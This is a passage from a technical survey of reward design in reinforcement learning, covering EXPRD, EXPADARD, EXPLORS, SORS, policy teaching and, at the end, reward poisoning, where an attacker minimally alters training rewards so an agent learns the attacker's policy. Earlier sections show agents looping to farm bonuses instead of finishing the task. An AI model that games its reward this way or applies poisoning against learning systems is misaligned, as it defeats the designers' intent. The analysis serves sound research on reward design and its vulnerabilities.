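The table shows how well a sparser reward does in the three-cell corridor. It gives the scores at horizons 0, 1 and 2 for the task reward, the best rewards that use one cell besides the exit cell, and shaping with V∗.

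| Reward | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward (cell 3 only) | −0.252 | −0.081 | 0 | −0.333 |
| Best reward on cells 1 and 3 | −0.171 | 0 | 0 | −0.171 |
| Best reward on cells 2 and 3 | −0.081 | 0 | 0 | −0.081 |
| Shaping with V∗ (all cells) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One reward that achieves the third row gives 0.09 for going right in cell 2 and −0.081 for going left there. The 0.09 is one step away from cell 1 and so worth 0.081 in that cell, exactly the gap required there. The entries in cell 2 therefore guide the agent in both cells. Only the comparison of immediate rewards in cell 1 still fails.

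### Keeping the agent on the task

The score assumes that the agent follows π after its first action, so a reward can score well even if some other policy earns more. EXPRD therefore constrains the training reward so that, in every state, the long-run value of π's action exceeds that of every wrong action by a minimum margin. Each state's margin is the smallest gap in long-run value between its right and wrong actions under the task reward. EXPRD also limits the size of each reward.

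In the corridor, the 0.09 in cell 2 gives the agent a reason to step back from cell 3 and collect it again. Stepping back is now worth 0.9 × (0.09 + 0.9) = 0.891 and leaving is worth 1, so the gap has fallen from 0.19 to 0.109. Leaving is still better, but the constraint requires a gap of 0.19, so the designed reward must also subtract 0.081 for going left in cell 3. EXPRD allows this because goal states can always carry a reward.

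Without such a correction, a larger bonus could make the agent collect it repeatedly instead of leaving. If the bonus for going right in cell 2 were 1, an agent that stepped back and forth between cells 2 and 3 would collect it every second move, for a discounted total of 5.26. An agent that collected it once and left would get 1.9.

The constraints give the weak form of policy invariance if the task has a single optimal policy, or if the designer applies them to every optimal policy. In their experiments, Devidze and colleagues applied them to only one optimal policy, π. When two actions tie for best, this doesn't limit the reward on the action π doesn't take, so an agent could loop to collect a large reward there. In his doctoral thesis, Devidze checked the finished rewards for the main experiment and found no violation.

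### Choosing which states get a reward

Once the designer has chosen the states, each Q_h is a fixed weighted sum of the reward's entries, because π is fixed. Entries that the agent reaches sooner and more often have more weight. The gaps are differences between these sums, so they are linear in the reward. The negative hinge of a linear function is concave (it never curves upward), and so is a sum of such functions. Since the constraints are also linear, any local optimum is a global one, and standard solvers can find it. A solution always exists because the task reward satisfies the constraints.

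The bilevel problems discussed so far lack this property because the policy changes with the reward. EXPRD avoids the difficulty by fixing the policy in advance, which requires the designer to already know an optimal policy.

Choosing the states is harder. With a budget of B = 5 states and 48 candidates, there are about 1.7 million possible sets. EXPRD uses a greedy search. It tries adding each candidate to the goal states, solves the concave problem each time, and keeps the state that raises the score most. It repeats this until the budget runs out, which means solving the concave problem 48 + 47 + 46 + 45 + 44 = 230 times. In the corridor, the greedy search would pick cell 2 first.

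A designer who already has an idea of which states are important can add a bonus for those states, weighted by λ. At λ = 0 the score alone determines the choice, and at a very large λ the designer's preferences do.

Greedy search can fail when two states help only as a pair, since neither looks worth adding first. Devidze and colleagues prove a bound on this loss. Compared with the best reward on the goal states alone, the greedy choice achieves at least a fraction

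1 − e^(−c)

of the largest improvement that any B states allow. The number c depends on the problem and is smaller when states depend more on each other. In the general case that the theorem covers, c is at most 1, which guarantees 63% of the improvement. If c is 0.1, the guarantee is below 10%.

The theorem concerns the score, so it doesn't limit the number of episodes an agent needs. It applies to a modified score that penalizes large rewards, and it assumes that this score is smooth. It therefore doesn't directly cover the hinge score that Devidze and colleagues used in their experiments, because a hinge has a kink. The theorem also requires that changing the reward in any unchosen state would still affect the score noticeably. Without that condition, c can fall to 0, and the guarantee no longer holds.

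### Four rooms

The main test, ROOM, is a 7 by 7 grid with walls that divide it into four rooms. The agent receives a reward of 10 for moving right from the goal cell in the top right corner, and no other reward. One action in ten has the effect of a different action. The agent uses Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.95, and each episode lasts at most 50 steps.

The researchers also designed a reward by hand for five subgoal cells, the four doorways and the centre of one room. In each cell, the agent got 1 for an optimal action and −1 for any other. EXPRD designed one reward for the same five cells and three more for cells it selected. The table shows how many episodes the agent needed to reach a given share of the full task return, based on the average of 40 runs.

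| Reward | Non-zero states | Score | 25% | 75% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward | 1 | −0.156 | 1,688 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Handmade, five subgoals | 6 | −0.112 | 1,010 | never | never |
| EXPRD, same five subgoals | 6 | −0.107 | 49 | 773 | 14,252 |
| EXPRD, three cells it chose | 4 | −0.084 | 177 | 474 | 1,514 |
| EXPRD, five cells it chose | 6 | −0.071 | 37 | 280 | 822 |
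| EXPRD, no limit on cells | 49 | 0 | 9 | 48 | 90 |
| Shaping with the handmade reward's values | 49 | −0.080 | 35 | 79 | 146 |
| Shaping with V∗ | 49 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 15 |

With five cells that it selected, EXPRD cut the time to reach 95% by a factor of 25 compared with the task reward. Shaping with V∗ was 55 times faster than EXPRD. So a sparse reward can teach much faster than the task reward, but in this test the readable reward still took hundreds more episodes than shaping with V∗.

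The handmade reward is easy to read, but it misled the agent. In at least one cell, the best policy under this reward takes an action worth 4.84 less in task return than the best action. Loops are a likely reason. If moves never slipped, an agent that collected 1 at a doorway every second step would earn a discounted total of about 10.3, slightly more than the 10 for reaching the goal.

EXPRD fixed the handmade reward without moving the subgoals. The agent then reached 25% of the full return after 49 episodes and eventually passed 95%, but it reached 95% only about 30% faster than with the task reward. The cells EXPRD selected on its own also included doorways, so small differences in placement seem to matter a lot.

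The researchers also used a faster way to repair the handmade reward. They computed the optimal values under that reward and added them to the task reward as a potential, which cannot change the optimal policies. The agent then reached 95% after 146 episodes. A reward that misleads an agent can still contain useful information, but this repair assigns a number to each of the 49 cells, so the result is no longer sparse.

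The scores in the table come from a variant that averages over horizons 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and over states, and takes one value per state instead of summing over the wrong actions. They mostly agree with learning speed, but there are three exceptions:

- The handmade reward scores better than the task reward, though the agent never learns the task properly with it. This is why EXPRD needs constraints as well as a score.
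- The potential built from the handmade reward scores slightly worse than EXPRD's five-cell reward, but the agent learned more than five times faster with it.
- EXPRD without a limit on cells has the same perfect score as shaping with V∗, but the agent needed six times as many episodes to reach 95%. One likely reason is that the variant leaves out horizon 0, so a reward can score 0 even if the immediate rewards don't favour the right action.

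Eight rewards in one small grid can't show how well the score predicts learning speed in general. Devidze also tried other versions of the score and other sets of horizons, and the designed rewards still helped.

### A key and a goal

EXPRD has one variable for every state and action, so it becomes impractical in large worlds. For these, Devidze and colleagues group similar states, run EXPRD on the groups, and give every state its group's reward.

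The researchers tested this on LINEK, where the agent moves along a line from 0 to 1. It must pick up a key between 0.1 and 0.2, and then earns 10 for moving right once it is between 0.9 and 1. They cut the line into 20 segments and counted each segment once with the key and once without, which makes 40 groups.

The Q-learner used a finer division of the line, with 200 states in total. It failed to learn from the task reward, but it learned the task with an EXPRD reward on five groups besides the goal, as it did with denser rewards. The five-group version gave a large reward for picking up the key, which a person would probably have rewarded too. Devidze shows learning curves for this test but gives no episode counts, so it is harder than in ROOM to judge how much sparseness slows learning.

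The rewards also helped both a Q-learner with 400 states and a neural-network policy that received the exact position, although the network gained somewhat less. This evidence is useful because a designer may not know how the learner will represent the world.

Devidze also proves that a policy trained on such a reward loses at most

2ε_R / (1 − γ)² + γ ε_T R_max / (2(1 − γ)³)

of the best task return. Here R_max is the largest allowed reward. Within a group, ε_R is the largest difference in task reward between two states, and ε_T is the largest difference in their chances of moving to each group. In LINEK, where γ = 0.95 and R_max = 10, the second term is 38,000 ε_T. It exceeds the largest possible return, 10, once ε_T is above about 0.0003. But two points in the same segment often land in different segments after the same move, which makes ε_T larger than 1. The guarantee is therefore empty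 for LINEK, and the case for grouping states there rests on the experiments.

### Rules, stages and few entries

EXPRD measures readability by counting the states with a non-zero reward, which can misjudge a reward with a simple pattern. In LINEK, for example, the agent could lose 1 for moving away from the key when it doesn't have it, and lose 1 for moving left when it does. These two rules are easy to read, but they would use up almost the whole budget because they put a penalty at nearly every point on the line.

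These rules form a small decision tree. Each branch tests something about the state and action, and each leaf gives a reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method by Bewley and Lécué that learns such trees from human preferences. A tree can cover a large world with a few tests, but it becomes hard to read if it needs many branches.

A *reward machine* divides the task into stages, each with its own reward function, and has rules for moving between them. For LINEK, it could give a reward of 1 when the agent picks up the key, move to a second stage, and give 10 at the goal. No rule leads back to the first stage, so the agent can get the first reward only once, which prevents the kind of loop that the handmade reward in ROOM allowed. However, it doesn't help the agent find the key, and a subgoal off the best route could still draw the agent away from that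 route.

Devidze concludes that trees and reward machines make rewards more readable but don't guarantee policy invariance or fast learning. His approach can combine such a structure with a score and constraints. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) replaces EXPRD's score with one that also takes the learner's current policy into account, and uses a tree-shaped reward in LINEK. Devidze suggests temporal logic as another structure, for rules such as "charge the battery before reaching the goal".

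People can also understand a reward without being able to predict what an agent will do with it. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a reward for every step forward was easy to read, but it made the agent walk in circles.

### Evidence from people

Devidze tested his rewards only on computer agents and left studies with people for future work. Little other research addresses this. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) found no comprehensive way to measure how well a person understands a reward, and no study comparing a broad range of explanations.

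The closest evidence comes from *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023), where people used simplified versions of a reward. In a colour-based task, people were worse at ranking the reward's features when the simplified version distorted the reward more. Distortion didn't significantly affect how well they picked the best demonstration. More complex versions of one reward seemed to take more mental work, but this trend wasn't significant either.

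The agent trains on the same EXPRD reward that people read, so readers don't see a distorted version. Its advantage for people would have to come from lower complexity, and the evidence for that benefit is weaker.

Splitting a reward into components can also help people understand it. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), some people saw an agent's expected reward split into components, such as the part that came from speeding up. In both a driving game and a Pac-Man game, they judged the agent's preferences more accurately than people who saw only video summaries of its behaviour. They did not rate the explanations any higher, so asking people whether a reward seems clear may not reveal how well they understand it.

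*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tests whether an explanation helps people correct a reward, which is closer to what a designer needs than a rating of clarity. People guided a real robot arm that had to keep a mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and people. The researchers varied how the robot asked for corrections, including whether it explained the problem in terms of the reward's features. They then measured how good a reward the robot could learn from each person's demonstrations.

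### Training on one reward and reading another

If the only purpose of readability is to let someone check the reward, the agent may not need a sparse reward at all. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use potential-based shaping in reverse. They start with a reward r that is hard to read and search for the potential Φ that minimizes the average size of

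r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The resulting reward has the same optimal policies as r but tends to have more entries near 0. The paper treats sparseness as sufficient for readability but not necessary, so it also searches for a version that changes smoothly over time and suggests showing people several versions.

In a 10 by 10 grid, researchers added either distance-based or random shaping to a reward of 1 at a single goal. In both cases, the search recovered a reward close to the original. The same method would suit ROOM, where removing the shaping terms from the fastest reward leaves the task reward, which is non-zero in only one state. The agent could then train on the dense version while a person inspected the sparse one.

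The method worked less well on rewards learned from demonstrations or from preferences between behaviours, which remained hard to read in the grid. Jenner and Gleave suggest that the leftover noise reflects real errors in the learned rewards, since shaping cannot remove a difference that affects which policies are best. This helps anyone looking for tampering, because an attack that changes the optimal policy would also remain visible in some form. However, Jenner and Gleave warn that in practice an agent may learn a different policy from the dense reward than from its sparse equivalent.

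General-purpose tools for interpreting rewards are a poor substitute for a reward that people can read. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. They found that learned rewards often relied on accidental features of the environment, but that the maps often highlighted irrelevant changes in reward.

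Using one reward for training and another for reading doesn't help when the learner is a person. Someone who learns from points in a surgical simulator has to understand the reward, so a table of hundreds of small penalties would be of little use even if it were perfectly informative.

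## Should the reward change as the learner improves?

EXPRD designs its reward before training starts and never revises it. But a reward that helps a beginner may be useless later. In the three-cell corridor, an agent that moves at random gains a lot from a reward for going right in cell 3. Once it reliably goes right there, that reward helps little, and a reward in cell 2 would help more. Two agents with different habits may also need different rewards at the same point in training.

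To adapt the reward, a designer needs to know what the learner should improve next. That information can come from a teacher who knows a good policy, or from the learner's own experience.

### A teacher who watches the learner

Devidze and colleagues developed EXPADARD for a teacher who knows a good policy, called the target policy. In each round, the teacher finds the reward with the highest informativeness score for the learner's current policy, and the learner then updates its policy using that reward.

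The score starts from an objective that measures how well the learner would act after one update on reward R. The teacher judges this with the advantage A(s, a), which is the task return the agent gains or loses if it takes action a in state s and otherwise follows the target policy. Computing the objective directly would mean running the learner's update for every candidate reward. Devidze and colleagues instead derive the objective's gradient for a simple learner that keeps one number θ(s, a) for each state-action pair and takes one policy-gradient step.

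In that update, the reward moves θ(s, a) in proportion to d(s) π(a | s) [R(s, a) − R̄(s)]. Moving θ(s, a) then changes performance in proportion to d_T(s) π(a | s) [A(s, a) − Ā(s)]. Multiplying the two and adding up over all states and actions gives the score:

I(R) = Σ d_T(s) d(s) π(a | s)² [ A(s, a) − Ā(s) ] [ R(s, a) − R̄(s) ].

Here π is the learner's policy, d_T(s) is how often the target policy visits s, and d(s) is how often the learner does. The bars mark averages over the learner's choice of action. This version assumes a learner that considers only immediate reward. The paper calls this case h = 1, though it corresponds to horizon 0 in EXPRD.

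The first bracket is positive for actions that are better than the learner's average choice, and the second is positive for actions that R favours, so the score is high when the two agree. The visit counts limit the score to states that both policies reach. The factor π(a | s) appears twice, once because the learner has to try an action to learn from its reward, and once because changing the number for a rare action in this kind of policy hardly changes what the agent does.

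A state with two actions contributes 2p²(1 − p)² × (advantage gap) × (reward gap), where p is the learner's chance of choosing correctly. The table applies this formula to the corridor with a reward gap of 1, leaving out the visit counts.

| Learner's current policy | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin flip everywhere | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| 95% correct in cell 3 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.001 |
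| 95% correct in cells 2 and 3 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If the teacher could reward only one cell, the best cell to reward would change from cell 3 to cell 2 and then to cell 1 as the agent learned.

Another weakness of the formula is that it gives the same weight to a state where the learner is right 95% of the time as to one where it is wrong 95% of the time, although the learner needs far more help in the second. This is short-horizon bias again, because a single update does little to correct such a consistent mistake.

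EXPADARD can also restrict the reward to a readable form and require policy invariance. The invariance constraint requires each action's loss, compared with following the target policy, to be at least as large under the training reward as under the task reward. If the target policy is optimal, this guarantees the weak form of invariance. The constraint also applies to actions that tie for best, which EXPRD left unconstrained in the experiments.

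### A convergence theorem with an easy learner

Devidze and colleagues prove that EXPADARD gets the learner to choose the best action in every state within a number of rounds proportional to |A|, the number of actions. In the worst case, only one action scores below average in each round, so the learner drops the bad actions one at a time.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The teacher can set every entry of the reward freely within a fixed range, with no readability or invariance constraints. The learner looks only at immediate rewards and switches completely to the action with the highest reward in every round. A teacher could train this learner in a single round by giving the right action the maximum reward and all others the minimum. The theorem is therefore a check that the score leads to a sensible result, and it doesn't show that adapting the reward saves time.

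The proof also has a gap. The score gives no weight to actions the learner has stopped taking, and the proof's formula assigns the maximum reward wherever the reward doesn't affect the score. With two actions, the learner would stop taking the wrong action in the first round, find both rewards equal in the second, and go back to choosing at random. The argument works if the teacher keeps the old reward in such cases and both policies visit every state.

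The target policy need not be optimal. The learner converges to the action with the highest advantage over the target policy, so it can end up better than that policy.

### One learner and several different ones

The experiments used a version of ROOM whose reward could distinguish only ten areas and a version of LINEK whose reward had the form of a small tree. The learner was REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with a tabular policy. The alternatives were the task reward, EXPRD's reward, and a reward that met the constraints without maximizing any score.

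In one setting, the learner started with a random policy. In the other, the researchers used five learners with different bad habits. In ROOM, for example, these learners had a 50% chance of choosing a suboptimal action at various doorways. EXPADARD led to the fastest learning in both environments, and in ROOM its advantage was larger with the varied learners, as one would expect if the benefit comes from adapting to each learner.

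The comparison doesn't isolate that benefit, because EXPADARD differs from EXPRD in its score as well as in its updates. A fairer control would compute EXPADARD's reward once, for the initial policy, and then keep it fixed.

### When the agent has never seen a reward

Without a teacher, the agent can judge its actions only by the task rewards it receives. LIRPG works this way, so its outer gradient is 0 as long as the task return is 0. Changing the intrinsic reward might well help the agent find the goal, but the agent's experience contains no evidence of that.

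Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2022), in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, address this with a method called EXPLORS. It trains the agent on

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + R_φ(s, a) + B(s),

where R_φ is a learned reward and B is a bonus for rarely visited states. The bonus is

B(s) = λ / √( (λ/B_max)² + number of visits to s ).

The exploration bonus starts at B_max and shrinks with each visit. If λ and B_max are both 1, the bonus falls to 0.5 after 3 visits and 0.1 after 99. It doesn't depend on the task reward, so it can guide the agent before the agent has found any.

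The learned part uses almost the same formula as EXPADARD, with the agent's own returns in place of the teacher's advantages:

φ ← φ + η Σ π(a | s) [ G − V(s) ] ∇_φ [ R_φ(s, a) − R̄_φ(s) ].

Here G is the task return that followed the action, V(s) is an estimate of the usual return from s, and η is the step size. If an action led to more than the usual return, the update raises its reward relative to the other actions in that state. Unlike LIRPG's formula, this one also works for Q-learning.

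Devidze and colleagues analyse a chain where the agent starts at a middle cell, with n₁ cells to its right and n₂ to its left. Only the right end gives a reward. The table shows how many steps a simplified learner needs to find the best policy.

| Added to the task reward | Steps needed | With n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | at least 2^(n₁−1) on average | at least 524,288 |
| Learned reward only | at least 2^(n₁−1) on average | at least 524,288 |
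| Bonus only | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 |
| Both | at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | at most 62 |

The bonus leads the agent to the goal, and the learned reward lets it use that discovery at once. With the bonus alone, the agent needs about n₁ times as many steps, perhaps because the goal's value has to spread back one cell at a time, as in the corridor.

The exponential numbers seem to come from how the simplified learner explores. In this chain, an agent that flipped a new coin at every step would take about 1,300 steps on average to first collect the reward. An ordinary random learner would therefore gain less from the bonus than the theorem suggests.

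### Chains, rooms and wrong keys

The chain in the experiments was harder than the one in the theorem because each episode ended after 40 steps. An agent that moved by coin flip would reach the reward in about one episode in 1,500. The researchers trained REINFORCE and Q-learning for 30,000 episodes, with 20 runs of each. They also tested REINFORCE on ROOM and on a new version of LINEK with ten keys, only one of which was correct.

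Each environment had a second version with a *distractor*, a place where the agent could collect a reward of 0.01. In the chain, the distractor was on the side away from the goal. In LINEK, the agent got the small reward for reaching the goal with the wrong key or no key.

EXPLORS performed best in all three environments, with and without distractors. It also did better than the bonus or the learned reward alone, which supports combining them.

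Learning a reward from early successes is risky when there are distractors. In the chain with a distractor, all three methods that learned a reward without a bonus could fail or settle on a poor policy. In LINEK with distractors, they did worse than the plain task reward. If the agent finds the 0.01 reward first, the outer level increases the training reward for going there, which makes the agent less likely to find the larger reward.

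Two of those three methods were adaptations of earlier work. The adapted version of LIRPG did not compute the original meta-gradient, so these results are weaker evidence about LIRPG itself. All the environments were small, and Devidze and colleagues leave continuous and more complex ones to future work.

*Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a single reward to encourage exploration and favor states that have led to success. The reward is an estimate of how often the agent has succeeded after visiting a state, drawn at random from a Beta distribution that narrows as data accumulate. If the distribution starts out uniform, a state with no visits gets a random reward between 0 and 1, while a state with eight visits and no successes gets 0.1 on average. So before the first success, this reward would work much like a novelty bonus.

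### Ranking the agent's own attempts

Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, avoid the meta-gradient altogether. Their method, SORS, ranks the agent's past attempts by task return and trains a reward network to reproduce the ranking. If R_φ(τ) is the total learned reward of an attempt τ, the network's predicted probability that τ₁ is better than τ₂ is

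exp(R_φ(τ₁)) / [ exp(R_φ(τ₁)) + exp(R_φ(τ₂)) ].

Training makes this probability agree with the ranking. The agent then learns only from the network's reward, which gives it feedback at every step. The objective does not measure learning speed. Memarian and colleagues decided against using the learned reward as a potential because the agent can "learn away" a potential's effect over time.

They prove that two rewards have the same optimal policies if they rank all possible sequences of steps in the same order and the environment is deterministic. The environment must be deterministic because a ranking doesn't record how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose an agent can take a certain return of 1 or a fair coin flip between 0 and 3. The gamble is better, with an average of 1.5. A learned reward that scores returns of 0, 1 and 3 as 0, 2 and 3 keeps their order but makes the certain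 option better.

The first condition is even more restrictive because it covers sequences of every length, including single steps. Any two steps with no task reward are tied, so the learned reward must give them the same value. One such step must also tie with two in a row, so that value must be 0. Taken literally, the theorem therefore requires the learned reward to be 0 wherever the task reward is 0, which rules out the dense rewards that SORS is meant to find. Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't strictly meet the theorem's assumptions.

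The researchers tested SORS on six simulated bodies, delivering the task reward every 20 steps. They trained SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, for a million steps with five random seeds. SORS learned faster than SAC did with the delayed reward on all six bodies. It also learned about as fast as SAC did with the undelayed reward on every body except HalfCheetah.

In these tasks, SORS always had attempts with different returns to rank. If every attempt returns 0, they all tie and the ranking contains no information. SORS also ignores the size of returns, so a return of 0.01 beats 0 just as clearly as a return of 1 does. *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to get more from scarce rewards by also learning from transitions that had none. On five Atari games with sparse rewards, its method did better than both the underlying algorithm and an earlier method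 that learned only from labelled outcomes.

### Giving the job to a second agent

*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2021) uses two agents. The Controller learns the task, and the Shaper decides when to add reward and how much. The Shaper receives a fixed penalty each time it switches the extra reward on, so it learns to do this only where it seems worthwhile.

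When the Shaper chooses the number b_t at time t, the Controller receives the extra reward

b_t − b_{t−1}/γ.

These terms telescope. With γ = 0.9, if the Shaper chooses 1 and then 0, the Controller gets a bonus of 1 followed by a penalty of about 1.11 one step later, and the two cancel after discounting. Each intervention starts and ends at 0, so the Shaper can change when the Controller receives reward but not the discounted total. Mguni and colleagues use this to prove that the optimal policy stays the same even though the Shaper's behaviour changes during training.

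The Shaper also gets a bonus when the Controller enters a rarely visited state, so the Shaper can learn before any task reward appears. Because only the Shaper gets this bonus, the Controller has no direct incentive to seek novelty. Mguni and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier shaping methods on sparse-reward tasks.

A reward agent like the one in Pappalardo and colleagues' work has more freedom than the Shaper but lacks this guarantee. If it learns only from task reward, it also has LIRPG's problem until the first success, although its random early choices may help the learner explore.

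### The cost of a moving reward

Changing the reward makes a learner's existing value estimates wrong, as changing the discount factor did for Xu and colleagues. If an agent receives 0.01 at every step forever and γ is 0.99, the value of its state is 1. If the reward rises to 0.02, the correct value becomes 2, but an update that builds on the old estimate gives only 0.02 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.01. The error shrinks by 1% each time the agent updates all its estimates, so halving it takes 69 rounds. If the outer level changes the reward again before then, more than half the error still remains.

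Changing the reward function also makes stored rewards out of date, which affects the many algorithms that keep past transitions in a buffer and learn from them repeatedly. SORS avoids this by recomputing rewards with the latest network, but that doesn't correct the value estimates the agent has already learned. Recomputing is also harder if the reward depends on something the buffer doesn't contain, such as the number of visits at the time.

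The usual precaution is to change the reward more slowly than the policy. SORS revises its reward every 1,000 steps and averages four reward networks to reduce variation between runs. EXPLORS also updates the policy more often than the learned reward. In the main EXPADARD experiments, the learner updated every 2 episodes and the teacher revised the reward every 5. When the teacher waited 100 or 1,000 episodes between revisions, results varied less and overall performance was no worse. The reward therefore did not need frequent revision as the learner improved, at least in those small environments.

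A designer can also plan the changes in advance. *Planner-R1* (2025) trains language models to write plans that must satisfy many constraints. The reward first gives partial credit for each constraint, then for whole categories, and finally only for a plan that passes everything. The paper states that all these rewards have the same optimal policy. That is true if the model can always produce a perfect plan, which gets full marks at every stage. If it can't, partial credit may favour plans that reliably satisfy most constraints over riskier ones that sometimes satisfy them all.

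Devidze suggests that language models could also refine their own rewards, but warns that they can generate plausible falsehoods, so such rewards would need a guarantee of policy invariance. Training several agents together adds another source of instability, because each agent's environment changes as the others learn. *ARMS* (2026) learns shaping rewards for this setting with one set of parameters for all agents.

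There is little theory on how fast a reward can safely change. Bahrpeyma's 2026 review describes the relationship between adaptation speed and the learner's stability as unresolved.

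## What is the smallest change of reward that makes an agent adopt a chosen policy?

*Policy teaching* is the problem of changing an agent's reward as little as possible so that the agent prefers a target policy that the teacher has chosen. The agent already has preferences, like a child whose parent offers extra television time or a customer whose shop offers a discount. Most of the methods so far put no penalty on changing the reward, but the parent and the shop both have a reason to offer no more than they need to.

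### Paying an agent to change its behaviour

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, consider a teacher who can add a nonnegative bonus to any state. The agent then plans the best policy for its own reward plus the bonuses. The teacher minimizes the expected discounted sum of bonuses the agent receives while following the target policy. The target policy must outperform every alternative by a margin ε, because an agent faced with a tie might choose something else. If the teacher knows the agent's reward, this is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly.

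Bonuses on states cannot produce every policy. Suppose there are two states, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other. The agent would strictly prefer staying in both only if each state were worth more than the other, which is impossible. Bonuses on actions avoid this problem because the teacher can reward only the target action in each state.

Usually the teacher doesn't know the agent's reward. Watching the agent helps the teacher infer it, because the agent's policy must be the best one for that reward, but the teacher still can't tell how strong the agent's preferences are. Zhang and Parkes give the example of a five-dollar discount on a car, which is too small to change anyone's mind.

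A teacher that doesn't know the agent's reward can learn about it from the agent's responses. The teacher guesses the reward, offers bonuses that would work if the guess were right, and observes what the agent does. Suppose an agent prefers action a to action b by 0.7, but the teacher knows only that the difference is between 0 and 1. The teacher guesses 0.5, adds a margin of 0.1, and offers a bonus of 0.6 for b. The agent still chooses a, so the difference must be at least 0.6. The teacher then guesses 0.8 and offers 0.9, and the agent switches. This bonus is slightly larger than necessary, since 0.8 would have been enough even with the margin. The method searches for bonuses that work within a budget rather than the smallest ones.

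With many states, the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour form a region with flat sides. If the teacher always guesses the centre of mass, each failed guess rules out at least 37% of the region's volume. For 100 states, rewards of at most 1 in size, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this gives a bound of about 1,130 rounds. Zhang and Parkes also tried a simpler rule, in which the teacher picks a guess and bonuses that satisfy all known constraints by the widest margin. In a simulated advertising network with up to 100 states, this took about 10 rounds on average.

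The method assumes that the agent doesn't think about future offers. A person who noticed that refusing led to a larger bonus would have a reason to keep refusing. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extended the approach to strategic agents, to teachers who see only part of the agent's behaviour, and to targets that specify only part of a policy.

### Measuring the change

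Later work usually measures how far the new reward function is from the old one, regardless of how much the agent collects. Write R for the original reward, R̂ for the new one and π† for the target policy. The problem is to

minimize ‖R̂ − R‖ subject to ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other policy π,

where ρ is a policy's long-run score under R̂.

A grid with 49 cells and four actions has about 3 × 10²⁹ policies, far too many to check one by one. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) proves that the teacher needs to compare the target only with policies that differ from it in a single state. The grid has 147 of these. The result assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state.

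To see why this is enough, suppose that every single-state change lowers the target's score by at least ε. The target is then the only optimal policy, because a policy that no single-state change can improve is optimal. Any other policy can be switched to the target's actions one state at a time, in an order that never lowers its score. If every remaining switch lowered the score at some stage, the current policy would be optimal among all mixtures of it and the target, but the target is one of those mixtures and scores higher. The last policy before the target differs from it in one state, so it scores at least ε less than the target. The original policy scores no higher than this last one, so it also scores at least ε less than the target.

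Changing the rewards doesn't change where actions lead, so each policy's score is a weighted sum of the rewards with fixed weights. The constraints are therefore linear, and the problem is convex. EXPRD uses similar constraints to keep its agent doing the intended task.

In the simplest example, there is one state, with a reward of 1.0 for action a and 0.4 for action b. The teacher wants the agent to choose b by a margin of 0.1, so b's reward has to rise by 0.7 relative to a's. To minimize the largest change to either reward, the teacher should split this equally, lowering a by 0.35 to 0.65 and raising b by 0.35 to 0.75. If the teacher instead minimizes the sum of the changes, every split is equally good because the total is always 0.7.

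The choice of measure, or norm, matters more when there are several alternatives. The table adds a third action, c, which also has a reward of 1.0.

| Measure of cost | Change to b | Change to a and to c | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest change | +0.35 | −0.35 each | 0.35 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | +0.467 | −0.233 each | 0.572 |
| Sum of changes | +0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The first measure spreads the change over all three entries, and the last concentrates it on one. Raising b is efficient because it improves b relative to both alternatives at once.

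When there are several states, a small change in reward can add up over time. Suppose the teacher wants the agent in the three-cell corridor to go left in every cell and never leave, with a margin of 0.1 in long-run value. If the teacher minimizes the largest change to any reward, the best solution raises the reward for every left move by 0.1 and lowers the reward for every right move by 0.1. Staying is then worth 0.1 per step forever, or 1 after discounting, while leaving is worth 0.9. If the teacher minimizes the total size of the changes, the best solution raises only the reward for going left in cell 1, by about 0.136, because an agent that always goes left spends nearly all its time there. The changes in the first solution total 0.6.

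### Reward poisoning

The same mathematics applies to *reward poisoning*, in which an attacker alters an agent's rewards during training so that it learns the attacker's policy. The attacker wants a small change because it is harder to notice.

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, study agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. They prove that if the record includes every action in every state, some change of rewards leads the agent to any given policy. They also bound the cost. Let D be the most that any target action falls short of the best alternative in long-run value under the original reward, plus the margin. If the record contains each action in each state once, the smallest possible largest change is between

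½(1 − γ)D and ½(1 + γ)D.

In the one-state example, D = 0.7 and there are no future states, so γ = 0 and both bounds equal 0.35. In the corridor, D = 0.19 + 0.1 = 0.29, which gives bounds of about 0.015 and 0.276. The true answer, 0.1, lies between them, but the upper bound is 19 times the lower one. The bounds are quite loose for agents that look far ahead.

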